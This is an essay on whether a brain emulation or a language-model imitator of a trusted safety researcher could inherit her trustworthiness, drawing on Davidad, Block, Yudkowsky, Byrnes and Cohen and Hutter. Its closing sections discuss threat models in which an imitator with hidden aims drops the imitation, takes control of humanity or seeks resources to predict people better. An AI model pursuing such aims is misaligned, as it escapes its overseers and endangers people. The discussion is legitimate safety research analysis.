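# Brain emulation and behavioral imitation as grounds for trusting a copy of a person

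## Two ways to copy a trusted person

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as a computer program. Researchers would record the brain's activity, map its wiring, and then compute what its neurons do next. Nobody has done this for a human. A second way of copying people already exists in rough form. Engineers can train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, on a person's writing and decisions until it answers much as that person would. Part of the interest in such copies comes from worry about AI. If advanced machines are hard to trust, a copy of a trustworthy person might be easier to trust. Max Schons, a researcher who surveys the field, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a hope of this sort first drew him to brain emulation, though the speed of AI development has since made him less sure of it.

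Suppose a laboratory relies on one careful safety researcher to review its most dangerous work, and she is about to retire. Engineers have made two copies of her, one from her brain and the other from thirty years of her reports, emails and decisions. The copies have given the same answers in every trial so far, and the laboratory must decide which one should take over her reviews.

Her colleagues trust her knowledge, though they could find much of it in a textbook. They also trust her values, because she cares whether people outside the building get hurt, and her judgment about which of forty pages holds the problem. And they have seen her refuse to sign with a deadline hours away and the director standing in her office. They inferred these qualities from a long record, since no single answer could have shown them all. That record is a guide to next year's reviews because the same person,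 with the same brain, would be doing them.

A new copy has reviewed nothing, and nobody has watched it work under pressure. Any confidence the laboratory has in it at first is *inherited trust*, which means trust in a copy because the original, the person it copies, earned it. Inherited trust would matter less after some years, when the copy had a record of its own, but in this line of work a serious mistake could come in the first month. Inherited trust makes sense only if whatever made the original reliable is also present in the copy.

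Her *mechanism* is the internal causal process that turns her situation into what she says and does. A *whole brain emulation*, or emulation, is a program that reproduces the causal processes of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. An *imitator* is a system trained to produce what the original would say or do, by whatever internal process. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the same distinction, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. It uses "simulation" for a system that only has to match the target's outputs, and "emulation" for one that has to match them by implementing the same internal dynamics. In these terms, an imitator is a simulation produced by training.

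The "chosen level of detail" is the *level of description*, the scale at which somebody models the brain: regions, cells, synapses or molecules. The model summarizes or leaves out whatever happens below that level, and the nematode worm has become the standard test case for how much the omissions matter. *Fidelity* is how closely a copy matches the original in some stated respect. An imitator could match the researcher's behavior closely without matching her neurons at all, while a crude emulation could roughly match her neurons and still answer badly. Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish whether a model is an emulation from how good an emulation it is.

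### How engineers would make each copy

Work on the emulation starts while the researcher is alive. Electrodes or microscopes record when her neurons fire, because a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly or how fast each cell responds. After she dies, technicians chemically fix her brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick and photograph every slice. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. This yields a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. The photographs are usually taken with electron microscopes, which reveal very little about the receptors and ion channels that help determine a synapse's strength, so modelers have to get that information elsewhere or guess.

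Modelers then write the program, representing each neuron as a set of equations with adjustable numbers. Schons estimates that a neuron with just a few synapses needs at least hundreds of these numbers. Modelers tune them until the simulated cells fire as the recorded ones did, then connect the result to a simulated body that feeds it sights and sounds and carries out its movements. Schons argues that any viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and chemical systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these. Without wiring that changes, the researcher's copy could not learn properly from its first month of reviews.

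Because the mapping destroys the woman's brain, the laboratory could never ask her and her emulation the same new question. It could compare the emulation only with what it had recorded of her beforehand.

Engineers can build an imitator without this apparatus. They collect the researcher's reports and decisions, along with the situation that prompted each one. They then give one of those situations to a neural network, usually one that has already learned language from a large amount of other people's text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the words she wrote more probable, and repeats this across the whole collection. To use the finished imitator, someone enters a new situation, and the program draws words from its probabilities one after another. Training never checks whether the network produces her words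 by the same process she used. However, she can be alive throughout, reading the imitator's answers and marking the ones she would never have given.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible. A true emulation would recall the actual memory or report that there was none. They argue that a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain, and that many different brains could have produced the same pages. This argument is not backed by an experiment, and it assumes a good emulation. If the mapping missed the synapses that held the memory, the emulation would lack it too and might make something up, as people sometimes do.

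For now only the imitator is available. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as covering the whole brain if it captures more than 90 percent of the neurons at once, and nobody has done that at single-neuron resolution in any organism. The best recordings capture about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the nematode worm *C. elegans*. In people, surgical teams have recorded around 100 of some 86 billion neurons at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes. The largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimeter, roughly a millionth of the whole. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so any claim about how a human emulation would behave is an inference from smaller brains, artificial networks or argument.

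Some projects can sound closer to emulating a person than they are. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, about the number in a human brain, at 1/120 of natural speed. Schons explains that the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, at a resolution far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Because most of the wiring was an educated guess, there is no reason to expect the simulation to have the scanned person's judgment.

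The phrase "digital twin" also needs care, because sources use it differently. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model would predict brain signals, and it would be based on about a hundred brains, whereas the laboratory wants a model of a single brain. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* summarizes a review that uses the term more strictly, for a model of one specific person that is updated with new measurements. According to the review, fidelity is limited by how much anyone can measure in a single living brain, and a full map of a human brain's synapses is far beyond present technical and economic means.

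### A table that adds and a table that talks

A smaller case shows why identical answers might not settle the laboratory's choice. Suppose someone copies a person who can add by recording her answers to every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 in a table of 10,000 entries. A program that looks up answers in the table will match her on every listed question, so an examiner who asks only those questions and sees only the answers can't tell them apart. But if the examiner asks for 100 + 5, the person says 105, while the table has no entry.

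Someone could patch the program to use the nearest entry when the exact one is missing. It would then answer 104, the sum of 99 and 5. That may be worse than no answer, since the program gives the wrong answer in the same way as the right ones.

A neural network trained on the same 10,000 sums might learn the rule for carrying digits instead of a table of answers, and then it would answer 105. The table and the rule both score 100 percent on the list, so the examiner cannot tell from the score which one the network learned. In the researcher's case, 100 + 5 corresponds to a situation *outside the training data*, meaning one unlike those in which anybody recorded her behavior, such as a type of hazard that nobody had thought of when she wrote her last report.

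In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational version of such a table. A judge types messages to a machine for an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so a very large team of programmers could, in principle, write a sensible reply to each opening remark the judge might type, then a sensible reply to each thing the judge might type next, and so on to the end of the hour. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The finished machine only follows the branch that the judge's typing selects. It would converse sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the cleverness in its replies is the programmers'.

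Block acknowledges that nobody could build the machine. Using a deliberately arbitrary guess of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, and a rate of 100 sentences per hour, he calculates that there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But his argument only needs the machine to be conceivable, because he is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. A conceivable machine that has this capacity but no intelligence is enough to refute that definition. He allows that Martians who process information quite differently could be as intelligent as people, so an unfamiliar mechanism does not by itself count against an imitator.

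The laboratory could safely use a complete, error-free table of what the researcher would say in every possible hour of review, whether or not the table involved any thought, so intelligence is not quite what it needs. Block's table has no gap like the missing 100 + 5 until the hour is up or the world changes. He concedes that it would contain nothing about events after its programmers finished, and compares it to a Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last twenty-five years. Block could ignore the table's impossible size in his argument, but that size is why mechanism matters for trust. Any copy that engineers can actually build has to produce most of its answers by some procedure, and that procedure determines how it responds to cases that were not recorded.

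In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott questions whether the machine is as stupid as it looks by asking where its table came from. Suppose cognitive science one day produces a working computational model of a mind. An automatic process could transform that model, step by step, into a giant table that gives the same replies, without a programmer having to think up any of them. If the model had mental states, McDermott sees no good reason to deny them to the table. One can reject that conclusion and still accept that a table's history matters, because entries generated by running a faithful model of Aunt Bertha carry her dispositions in a way that entries invented by writers do not.

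McDermott also notes that behavior includes more than words. Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Judges could detect a table that answered both at the same speed, so McDermott has it store a delay for every character. The table also needs a fixed time limit and judges who never compare their conversations, since otherwise they might notice that one table governs them all. The researcher's behavior could likewise include how long she hesitates and which page she turns back to, and an imitator trained only on her finished reports has seen none of that. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, similarly argues that his machine's linguistic behavior, rather than the process inside it, shows that it lacks intelligence.

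### What the laboratory would need to know

Matching behavior on the 10,000 sums plainly does not show a matching mechanism. A longer and more varied test would rule out more of the wrong mechanisms, and perhaps nearly all of them for some kinds of behavior. Neuroscientists face a version of this problem with AI models that predict how brains respond. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they are divided over whether such models will help explain how brains work. If a program does have to work like the person to predict them well enough, then more of our trust in the person carries over to the imitator than the addition table suggests.

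In a 2023 proposal for uploading people, the researcher known as Davidad argued for preferring an emulation because it would share the trusted person's mechanism. But a real emulation would share that mechanism only approximately, so the other question is whether a nearly matching mechanism gives nearly matching values.

A procedure copied with a single fault can still give many wrong answers. For example, a program could add column by column, as people learn to do at school, but never carry from the units to the tens. It would get 5,500 of the 10,000 listed sums right, and its answers to the other 4,500 would each be exactly 10 too low. The lookup table does much better on those sums. Outside the list, the faulty program still gets 100 + 5 right, because that sum needs no carrying, but it gets 105 + 5 wrong. These results don't show how a brain with some of its synapses missing or mistuned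 would behave, since brains may tolerate damage that ruins a sum. Anyone can also check a sum, but the laboratory has no comparable way to check the decisions for which it wants the researcher's copy.

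## Davidad's 2023 uploading proposal and the argument from shared mechanism

In May 2023, about thirty researchers met near Oxford to ask whether anyone could emulate a human brain before AI became dangerous. The organizers' report, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), describes emulation as a route to software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", where "aligned" means having goals that fit what people want. David Dalrymple of Oxford University, better known online as Davidad, gave a ten-minute talk there called *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines* (2023). He presented a plan that he thought might produce human emulations, or "uploads", before 2040 with unlimited funding.

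Davidad's plan responds to the risk that alignment researchers, who try to make advanced AI safe, will not finish before it arrives. Governments could slow AI down, or somebody could make the researchers more productive, which Davidad suggested doing by copying them and running the copies at higher speed. He defended the idea in autumn 2023 in a written dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the organizer, who writes as jacobjacob. The organizer compared the plan to OpenAI's project at the time to build an automated alignment researcher. He thought an emulated human might offer a better guarantee of its values than a language model would.

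Some advocates argue more broadly for "digital people", meaning emulated humans in general. Digital people could check the work of AI systems that produce far more than biological people can read, and they would narrow the gap in speed and numbers between humans and AI. The Foresight Institute report mentions both hopes, along with the worry that brain research could speed up dangerous AI. Both uses depend on the emulation keeping the values of the person it came from.

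### Six hundred thousand microscopes

Davidad ruled out the usual electron microscopy because he wanted to know which proteins sit in the cells' membranes. He favored expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak preserved tissue in a gel that swells, stretching the tissue evenly until individual synapses are visible under a light microscope. They can also add fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins, so that different receptors glow in different colors.

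A scan like this shows a brain that is no longer active, so to learn how the living brain behaved, Davidad proposed practicing on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish. Researchers would record an organoid's cells while they fired, then slice and scan it, and check whether a simulation built from the scan reproduced the recording. With enough pairs of scans and recordings, a machine-learning system could learn to turn scans into equations, and the team could then use it on a whole human brain. The organizer objected that an organoid doesn't do anything, so there is no behavior to check, whereas researchers who copied a worm could at least test whether the copy remembered where the worm had learned to look for food.

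Asked for the cost, Davidad worked it out on the spot:

- A human brain and spinal cord occupy about 1,400 cubic centimeters. Expansion by a factor of 11 in each direction multiplies that by 11³, giving about 1.9 cubic meters.
- One light-sheet microscope, which illuminates a thin layer of tissue at a time, covers about 10,000 cubic micrometers per second, or 10<sup>-14</sup> cubic meters. The whole job therefore takes 1.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> seconds of microscope time, roughly six million years.
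- Ten years is about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, so finishing in ten years takes about 600,000 microscopes.
- At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion, before research and operating costs.

At one per square meter, the microscopes would fill a square floor about 780 meters on a side. Davidad also estimated that a version using X-rays from particle accelerators would cost $3 billion. But X-rays can't distinguish many kinds of protein, so the cheaper version works only if a cell's receptors can be inferred from its shape and the size of its synapses.

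The price has probably fallen since. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo skeptical of the strategy, estimates 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion, assuming engineers can combine the fastest optics with the best tissue preparation. Extra rounds of staining would raise the figure proportionally. The memo also quotes Schons's guess that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, though he adds that it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer.

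### Computing conduct from its causes

Spending $120 billion on a copy is hard to justify if a cheap imitator would do. The organizer suggested a shortcut, which was to train a large network to predict brain activity instead of words. Thiergart feared that training would produce a network that had similar inputs and outputs but worked differently inside and behaved unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Davidad agreed. He said that if researchers had data on the physical causes of all the brain's information processing, they could predict that processing "deductively rather than inductively". The argument behind his brief remark runs roughly as follows.

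1. An imitator learns from a finite record of what the original did.
2. Many different rules fit any finite record, and they disagree about situations that the record leaves out.
3. The training method has built-in tendencies, called *inductive biases*, to settle on some rules over others. These biases, and not the original, decide which of the fitting rules the imitator ends up with.
4. In a new situation, therefore, the imitator may or may not do what the original would have done.
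5. The original's conduct, in new situations as in familiar ones, results from physical processes in her brain acting on what she sees and hears.
6. An emulation computes those processes from measurements of her brain, and its model contains every cause that matters.
7. In a new situation, therefore, the emulation does what she would have done, and nobody has had to guess a rule from her past behavior.

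An engineer has to predict how far a bridge will sag under a truck heavier than any that has crossed it. She could plot the sag under earlier trucks and extend the curve, but she can't tell from those points whether it should go on straight or start to bend. She could instead calculate the sag from the dimensions of the girders and the stiffness of the steel, without any data from earlier trucks. The calculation is the better guide as long as the bridge matches its drawings. If a weld has cracked, the calculation could be badly wrong, and the curve might come closer because it is based on measurements of the real bridge, including the crack.

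The engineer still relies partly on induction, since somebody measured the stiffness of steel on samples and assumed the girders were the same. Davidad's plan needs many such assumptions. It relies on machine learning to fill in the numbers the scan doesn't supply, and on neurons in a dish to stand in for neurons in a person. He said the biases of these learned parts would end up not affecting the result. That holds only if the measurements fully determine the learned parts.

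Still, it could help a great deal to guess how the safety researcher's neurons would respond rather than how she would. A kind of accident that nobody has imagined would be new to her, but each of her neurons would mostly receive familiar kinds of signals. Experimenters can also test a neuron on far more inputs than they can test a person on.

Each gap that engineers fill by training on results weakens the case for trusting the copy because, according to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, it is much easier to train a component to be useful than to train it to be human. The essay describes a hypothetical emulation that is just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly drifts, as learning rules that no brain ever used take over. Such an emulation, which nobody has built, would pass a short interview.

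In the dialogue, Sandberg called this kind of copy "humanish", meaning that it looks and behaves much like a person but works differently. He expected the constraints of a real brain's structure to favor human-like systems instead, though he thought many people would keep worrying about humanish ones. He argued that human-like minds have a practical advantage because people roughly understand them, including the ways they usually fail, and can tell when something is seriously wrong.

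The laboratory relies on this every day. When the researcher is exhausted, she slows down, gets short with people and asks for another day, and her colleagues know not to give her the most dangerous file. A humanish copy might start missing hazards without slowing down or sounding any different, so her colleagues' experience of her would not help them notice.

Because of the tuning stage, even a scan of a real brain could produce a humanish copy. One participant in the dialogue worried about "endless parameter-fiddling", in which modelers adjust a wrong model until it fits the recordings very well. As a remedy, Sandberg proposed experiments to test whether the causes of an emulation's responses resemble the causes of the same responses in living tissue. Researchers could run these experiments with organoids and animals, but for the person herself they would have only the recordings from before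 the scan.

### Every cause that matters

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the model contains every cause that matters. If it leaves one out, the emulation still computes its answers from a model, but one that doesn't quite match her. A good deal of the dialogue is therefore about what a scan can safely ignore.

Davidad began with what he called the standard argument. People can react in a fraction of a second, so the individual neurons involved must respond even faster. Chemicals can't spread far in that time, because diffusion time grows with the square of the distance. A small molecule crosses the gap at a synapse in less than a microsecond but needs more than ten minutes to drift a millimeter. Any fast signal that isn't crossing a synapse must therefore be electrical. Electrical signals depend on voltage differences, which in brain tissue exist only across membranes. It follows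 that all the brain's cognitive information processing depends on membranes and synapses, and a scan can skip most of the rest, including the chemical marks on DNA.

He thought people often took this too far and concluded that a map of shapes and connections would be enough. Membranes contain many kinds of protein, which turn chemical signals into electrical ones and determine how quickly the electrical signals fade. He guessed that at least dozens of kinds differ enough to matter. He put the chance that these proteins would hold up the project at about 70 percent, and the chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would do so at about 30 percent. According to the Foresight Institute, Renaud Jolivet argued at the Oxford workshop that modelers were overlooking glia, and Barry Bentley argued the same about signals that pass between neurons outside synapses.

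Tsvi, a commenter on the dialogue, raised a more basic objection. He wrote that most of what people care about involves thinking for more than five minutes, not three-second reactions. The speed argument rules out slow processes only for fast thought. Thinking a problem through may still depend on them, and in particular on changes to the synapses themselves.

The organizer replied with a thought experiment in which somebody uploads a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad just as she walks into the exam, and the emulation's synapses can't change. He suspected that the emulation would still do about as well as she would. Another commenter agreed that it might, but only because most of the relevant changes in her brain had already happened during months of practice. An emulation of the physicist Edward Witten that couldn't build new knowledge on new knowledge would still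 know far more string theory than GPT-4, then a leading language model, but it couldn't write groundbreaking papers.

Davidad conceded much of this. He wrote that he had said many times that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. The organizer had heard him compare such an upload to the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form new lasting memories after brain surgery. Davidad thought these uploads might still be useful if hard problems can be split into pieces that each take only a short stretch of thought, but he was very unsure whether they can. By then he had stopped pursuing uploading, partly because he doubted that even uploads with realistic learning would be enough to avert disaster.

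This matters more for the laboratory than it would for an exam. An emulation with fixed synapses might spot a dangerous valve on page three as quickly as the researcher would have, but it might have forgotten the valve by page forty. Some of the slow changes involved in remembering take place inside cells.

Steven Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) answered the dialogue with cases from biology in which the cause was hard to find. When a mother nurses, for example, certain neurons in her brain fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes her milk flow. These cells have no synapses or electrical junctions between them that would explain the timing. Gareth Leng's research group and others spent decades on the problem before a 2008 computer model reproduced the pulses. In that model, the cells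 release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue.

The milk-flow example shows that the speed argument can fail for a process that unfolds over minutes, though it doesn't show that judgment about hazards depends on anything similar. Leng's colleagues also knew exactly which behavior they were trying to explain, and brain emulators wouldn't. Byrnes argues more broadly that people who don't understand what a circuit is for can't tell whether their measurements have left out something important until the simulation behaves correctly. When it doesn't, they have little idea what to fix.

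Byrnes quotes a more optimistic view from the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson argues that the brain evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from everything else in the tissue. He notes that artificial ears and eyes already work without copying every detail of the originals. This is a fair reason to expect that a model of the brain can leave out a lot of detail, but it is less help in deciding which details to leave out. The comparison with implants is also limited, because a hearing implant connects to a brain that can adapt to its errors.

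Even so, Byrnes wishes the plan would work. He thinks a program that perfectly simulated one smart, nice adult would be a "pretty great situation" for safety, even if nobody could understand the program. He accepts that a complete model would yield a trustworthy copy, but doubts that anyone could know the model was complete.

### Whether the original deserves the trust

Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, argues that even an emulation that did exactly what the researcher would have done should reassure nobody, because people aren't aligned with one another. Having human desires is very different from caring about other people's. Stalin had a human brain and human values, and people everywhere have needed police and locks. Dearnaley concludes that even the best uploads couldn't safely have superhuman abilities, and that emulated people would compete with one another and with everybody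 else.

His objection defeats the general claim that software is safe because it comes from a human brain. It is weaker against inherited trust, which rests on one person's record. The laboratory would copy this researcher because of how she had behaved for thirty years, and it would have no reason to copy Stalin. According to the argument from shared mechanism, the copy only keeps the traits she already had, so it can't be more trustworthy than she was.

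However, a perfect emulation would also inherit whatever she had hidden. If she had disliked a colleague for years without saying so, the copy would have both the dislike and whatever had kept her quiet. An imitator trained on her reports might never learn either.

Another difficulty is finding a suitable person who would agree to be copied. One critic in the comments on the dialogue expected few volunteers for a scan that kills them, and thought those who did volunteer might well be fanatics. Others pointed to astronauts and mountaineers, and to people who are dying anyway. The researcher might be dying too, but a laboratory that has to wait for a volunteer can't simply choose the person it trusts most. Good values may also not be enough. Another commenter guessed that a community of ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years, would settle on a plausible-sounding solution that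 didn't work.

The skeptical 2026 memo expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation of a good person would stay trustworthy in circumstances so unlike a human life. The researcher once refused to sign while the director stood in her office. But she has never woken up without a body, learned that the person she was copied from was dead, or argued with a director who could pause her and restart her from yesterday's copy. A complete emulation would respond to all this as she would have, but nobody knows how she would have responded, and she may not have known herself.

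The memo also argues that developers can see much more inside language models and will have put far more effort into designing and testing them. An emulation would be software too, so its operators could do things they could never do with the living woman, such as recording any simulated neuron or giving it the same report a hundred times from the same starting state with one detail changed. But Byrnes describes an emulation built the way Davidad proposed as an enormous list of numbered neurons and their properties, with nothing labeled as a motive or a belief, so its operators might understand very little of the data even with access to all of it.

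The memo's comparison is with AI systems in general, but the laboratory's other candidate imitates one woman. If engineers built that imitator from a language model, they could use the same tools to look for signs that it was hiding something. Finding none would be encouraging, but they still wouldn't know whether the imitator would have refused to sign.

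## Whether a program that predicts a person must work like the person

The argument for emulation rests on the assumption that an imitator could answer as the researcher would while working quite differently inside. That might stop being possible as imitators improve. If predicting her very accurately required reproducing the way she thinks, a good enough imitator would share her mechanism, and the laboratory would not need to image her brain.

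Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a good enough predictor of people would be a different and more capable kind of mind than a human's. The AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that even a very advanced imitator of humans would be unlikely to cause human extinction. Their argument doesn't require the imitator to think like a human.

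A GPT is a language model that predicts the next word, as the laboratory's imitator does, so both works are about the same kind of program despite Yudkowsky's title.

### The actress

Yudkowsky imagines an outsider who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes. If she played you on stage, she would make those mistakes on cue, but that wouldn't mean she was prone to them. Similarly, a character in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about this comparison, says that predicting what people in a bar will say doesn't make the predictor drunk.

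Suppose the researcher tends to miss things near the end of a long file. Her emulation would miss a hazard on page 38 because its attention had flagged, as hers would have. An imitator might also leave the hazard out of its report, but it may first have to find the hazard to estimate how likely she was to overlook it. The two reports would then be identical, even though only the imitator had detected the hazard.

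Yudkowsky's argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Training scores a program on the probability it gave to the person's actual next word.
2. Giving that word a high probability can take more skill than the person needed to produce it.
3. Training therefore goes on rewarding improvement after the program has reached the person's level.
4. A program that becomes good at a harder and different task will probably not think as the person does.
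5. Accurate imitation is therefore poor evidence of person-like thinking.

Predicting a text can take more skill than producing it. Suppose somebody writes the number 829,348,951, followed by its two prime factors, 7,919 and 104,729. The writer can pick the primes first and multiply them. A predictor given only the first number must factor it, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for large enough numbers. Yudkowsky's less artificial example is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists learned the results by running the experiment, but a predictor has to work them out in advance.

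In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering people who think a program trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. The first three steps of the argument are enough to refute that view. The fourth is much less certain, and Yudkowsky writes only that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

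### Twenty yes-or-no choices

Predicting a person can be harder than being that person, even when the person does nothing clever. To stand in for the researcher, a copy has to run once and produce one answer, whereas a predictor has to spread probability over all the answers she might give, because its training score depends on the probability it assigned to the answer she gave.

Suppose a reviewer makes 20 yes-or-no choices, one for each component she might flag as dangerous. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of choices. If she is about equally likely to choose yes or no each time, any particular sequence has about a one-in-a-million chance. A faithful copy produces one of these sequences in a single run.

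Suppose an engineer wants to use the copy to estimate the probability of one particular sequence. He could rerun the review from the beginning many times, letting chance influences vary as they would in life, and count how often that sequence occurs. In 1,048,576 runs, it would occur once on average, and there is a 37 percent chance that it wouldn't occur at all. Estimating the probability to within about 10 percent would take some 100 million runs.

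The obvious reply is that he should score the choices one at a time, as engineers do when they train language models. The probability of the whole sequence is a product of 20 simpler ones:

P(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>20</sub>) = P(x<sub>1</sub>) × P(x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(x<sub>20</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>19</sub>)

P(x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>) means the probability of her second choice given her first. Each factor is about one half, which is easy to estimate by repeating a single choice. With 2,000 repetitions per choice, or 40,000 in all, the product is accurate to within about 10 percent. Reaching the same accuracy by counting whole sequences would take about two billion choices.

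This shortcut works if the engineer can return the copy to the moment before each choice, in the condition the researcher would have been in. The file and her earlier choices must therefore reveal everything about her that affects what she does next. Often they don't. Say she is alert on half her working days and tired on the other half, and that she flags a certain kind of component 90 percent of the time when alert but 50 percent of the time when tired. Before she starts, the right prediction is 70 percent. If she then flags three in a row, she is probably alert:

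P(alert) = 0.9<sup>3</sup> / (0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.5<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 85 percent

The right prediction for the fourth component is then 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 84 percent. The researcher never does this calculation. She is either alert or tired, and 84 percent is wrong in both cases. A predictor that can't tell which condition she is in has to average over the two.

Averaging over two conditions is easy, but twenty independent yes-or-no facts about her state of mind, such as whether she slept well or distrusts the supplier, would make 1,048,576 conditions, although a clever program might find shortcuts. Rerunning the copy brings back the original problem, because to learn what usually follows a particular set of 19 choices, the engineer would have to discard every run in which the copy chose differently, keeping about one in 524,288. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay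 that favors copying people by imitation, accepts this part of Yudkowsky's argument for the same reason.

There is some evidence that networks learn to do this averaging. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were trained to predict symbols from artificial sources with hidden states. The paper reports that the trained networks represented how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far, which is the same kind of quantity as the 85 percent above. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), researchers have found the same thing in recurrent networks, an older design. A predictor can therefore contain a running estimate of its source's condition that the source itself lacks. These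 sources were far simpler than a person, so it is a guess that an imitator of the researcher would track her tiredness in this way.

A program that predicts a person gives the same answer as a faithful copy of her if the program's data fully determine what she will do. One run of the copy then gives the answer, and the right probability for that answer is 100 percent. A deterministic brain isn't enough, because a predictor that doesn't know whether she slept, for example, still has to average over both possibilities. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* therefore proposes giving the imitator recordings of the person's brain.

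### What a program with limited resources would learn

Perfect prediction may require a superhuman mind, but nobody is going to build a perfect predictor. Alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, in a reply to Yudkowsky, thought this undermined the conclusion about how such programs think. He noted that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and that the difficulty of the task tells us very little about their minds. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, gave the example of a rock paper scissors game in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without any ability to do that.

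Kulveit divided a person's errors into random and systematic ones. A program with limited computing power would waste most of it by trying to predict the random errors. The simplest way to predict the systematic ones is often to emulate the process that causes them. For example, the faulty adder never carries from the units to the tens. A program could predict her answers by working out each correct sum and subtracting 10 whenever she should have carried, but it would be simpler to add without carrying.

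The same could be true of page 38. If the researcher misses things there because she stops cross-checking late in a long file, a limited program might just learn to cross-check less toward the end. It would then miss the hazard for a reason similar to hers. But Kulveit thought limits on computing power and differences in design could push a program either toward human ways of thinking or away from them.

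He also pointed out that human brains devote part of their effort to predicting their next sensory input. *Astral Codex Ten's Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* develops the same comparison. If brains that predict can also reason and care about things, we can't tell what kind of mind a program has just from knowing that it was trained to predict.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a predictor near the limit of predictive accuracy would think in very unhuman ways, but he expected AI to transform the world long before then. Until that transformation, he considered it an open question whether a model's most useful thinking is the internal work of predicting what a human would say or the human-like reasoning it writes out as its prediction. One could test this by asking a model to forecast how news stories will turn out, first directly and then by predicting a person's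 step-by-step reasoning about each story. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from reasoning steps it has copied from people.

The laboratory could try this by asking the imitator for a verdict on a file, first directly and then after writing out the researcher's working notes. Better verdicts after the notes would suggest that her written steps helped, though part of the gain might come from the extra computation. Even a clear result would concern only her written reasoning, and wouldn't show that the program shared whatever made her choose those steps.

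Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses the theatrical comparison. In 2026 it described a "persona selection model" in which a language model is like an actor or author who can simulate many characters, including the AI assistant that people talk to. But Anthropic reports human-like patterns, too, in how these assistants generalize from their training and represent their own behavior internally. So a program could resemble an actor in some ways and still have much in common with the people it plays.

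### Whether the actress wants anything

An actress may have her own reasons for taking a part. If an imitator also had its own aims, it could stop resembling the researcher as soon as the imitation no longer served those aims.

Cohen and Hutter argue from human behavior that an advanced imitator of humans is very unlikely to take control of humanity and let people die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept everyone's extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would therefore be easy to tell from a human. Training aims to make the imitator indistinguishable from humans, and an advanced one will probably come close.

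The historical premise is weaker than it looks, because nobody has ever been able to take total control. There is no record of how a human would act with that power, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that few people would accept extinction. That claim is plausible, but avoiding extinction is a very modest standard, since an imitator could meet it and still approve a leaking valve.

Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper on six arguments that imitation could go catastrophically wrong. One of them, which they trace to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, concerns the part of a predictor that decides what to think about next. This part has the goal of predicting accurately, and most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so it might try to gain control over people to predict them better.

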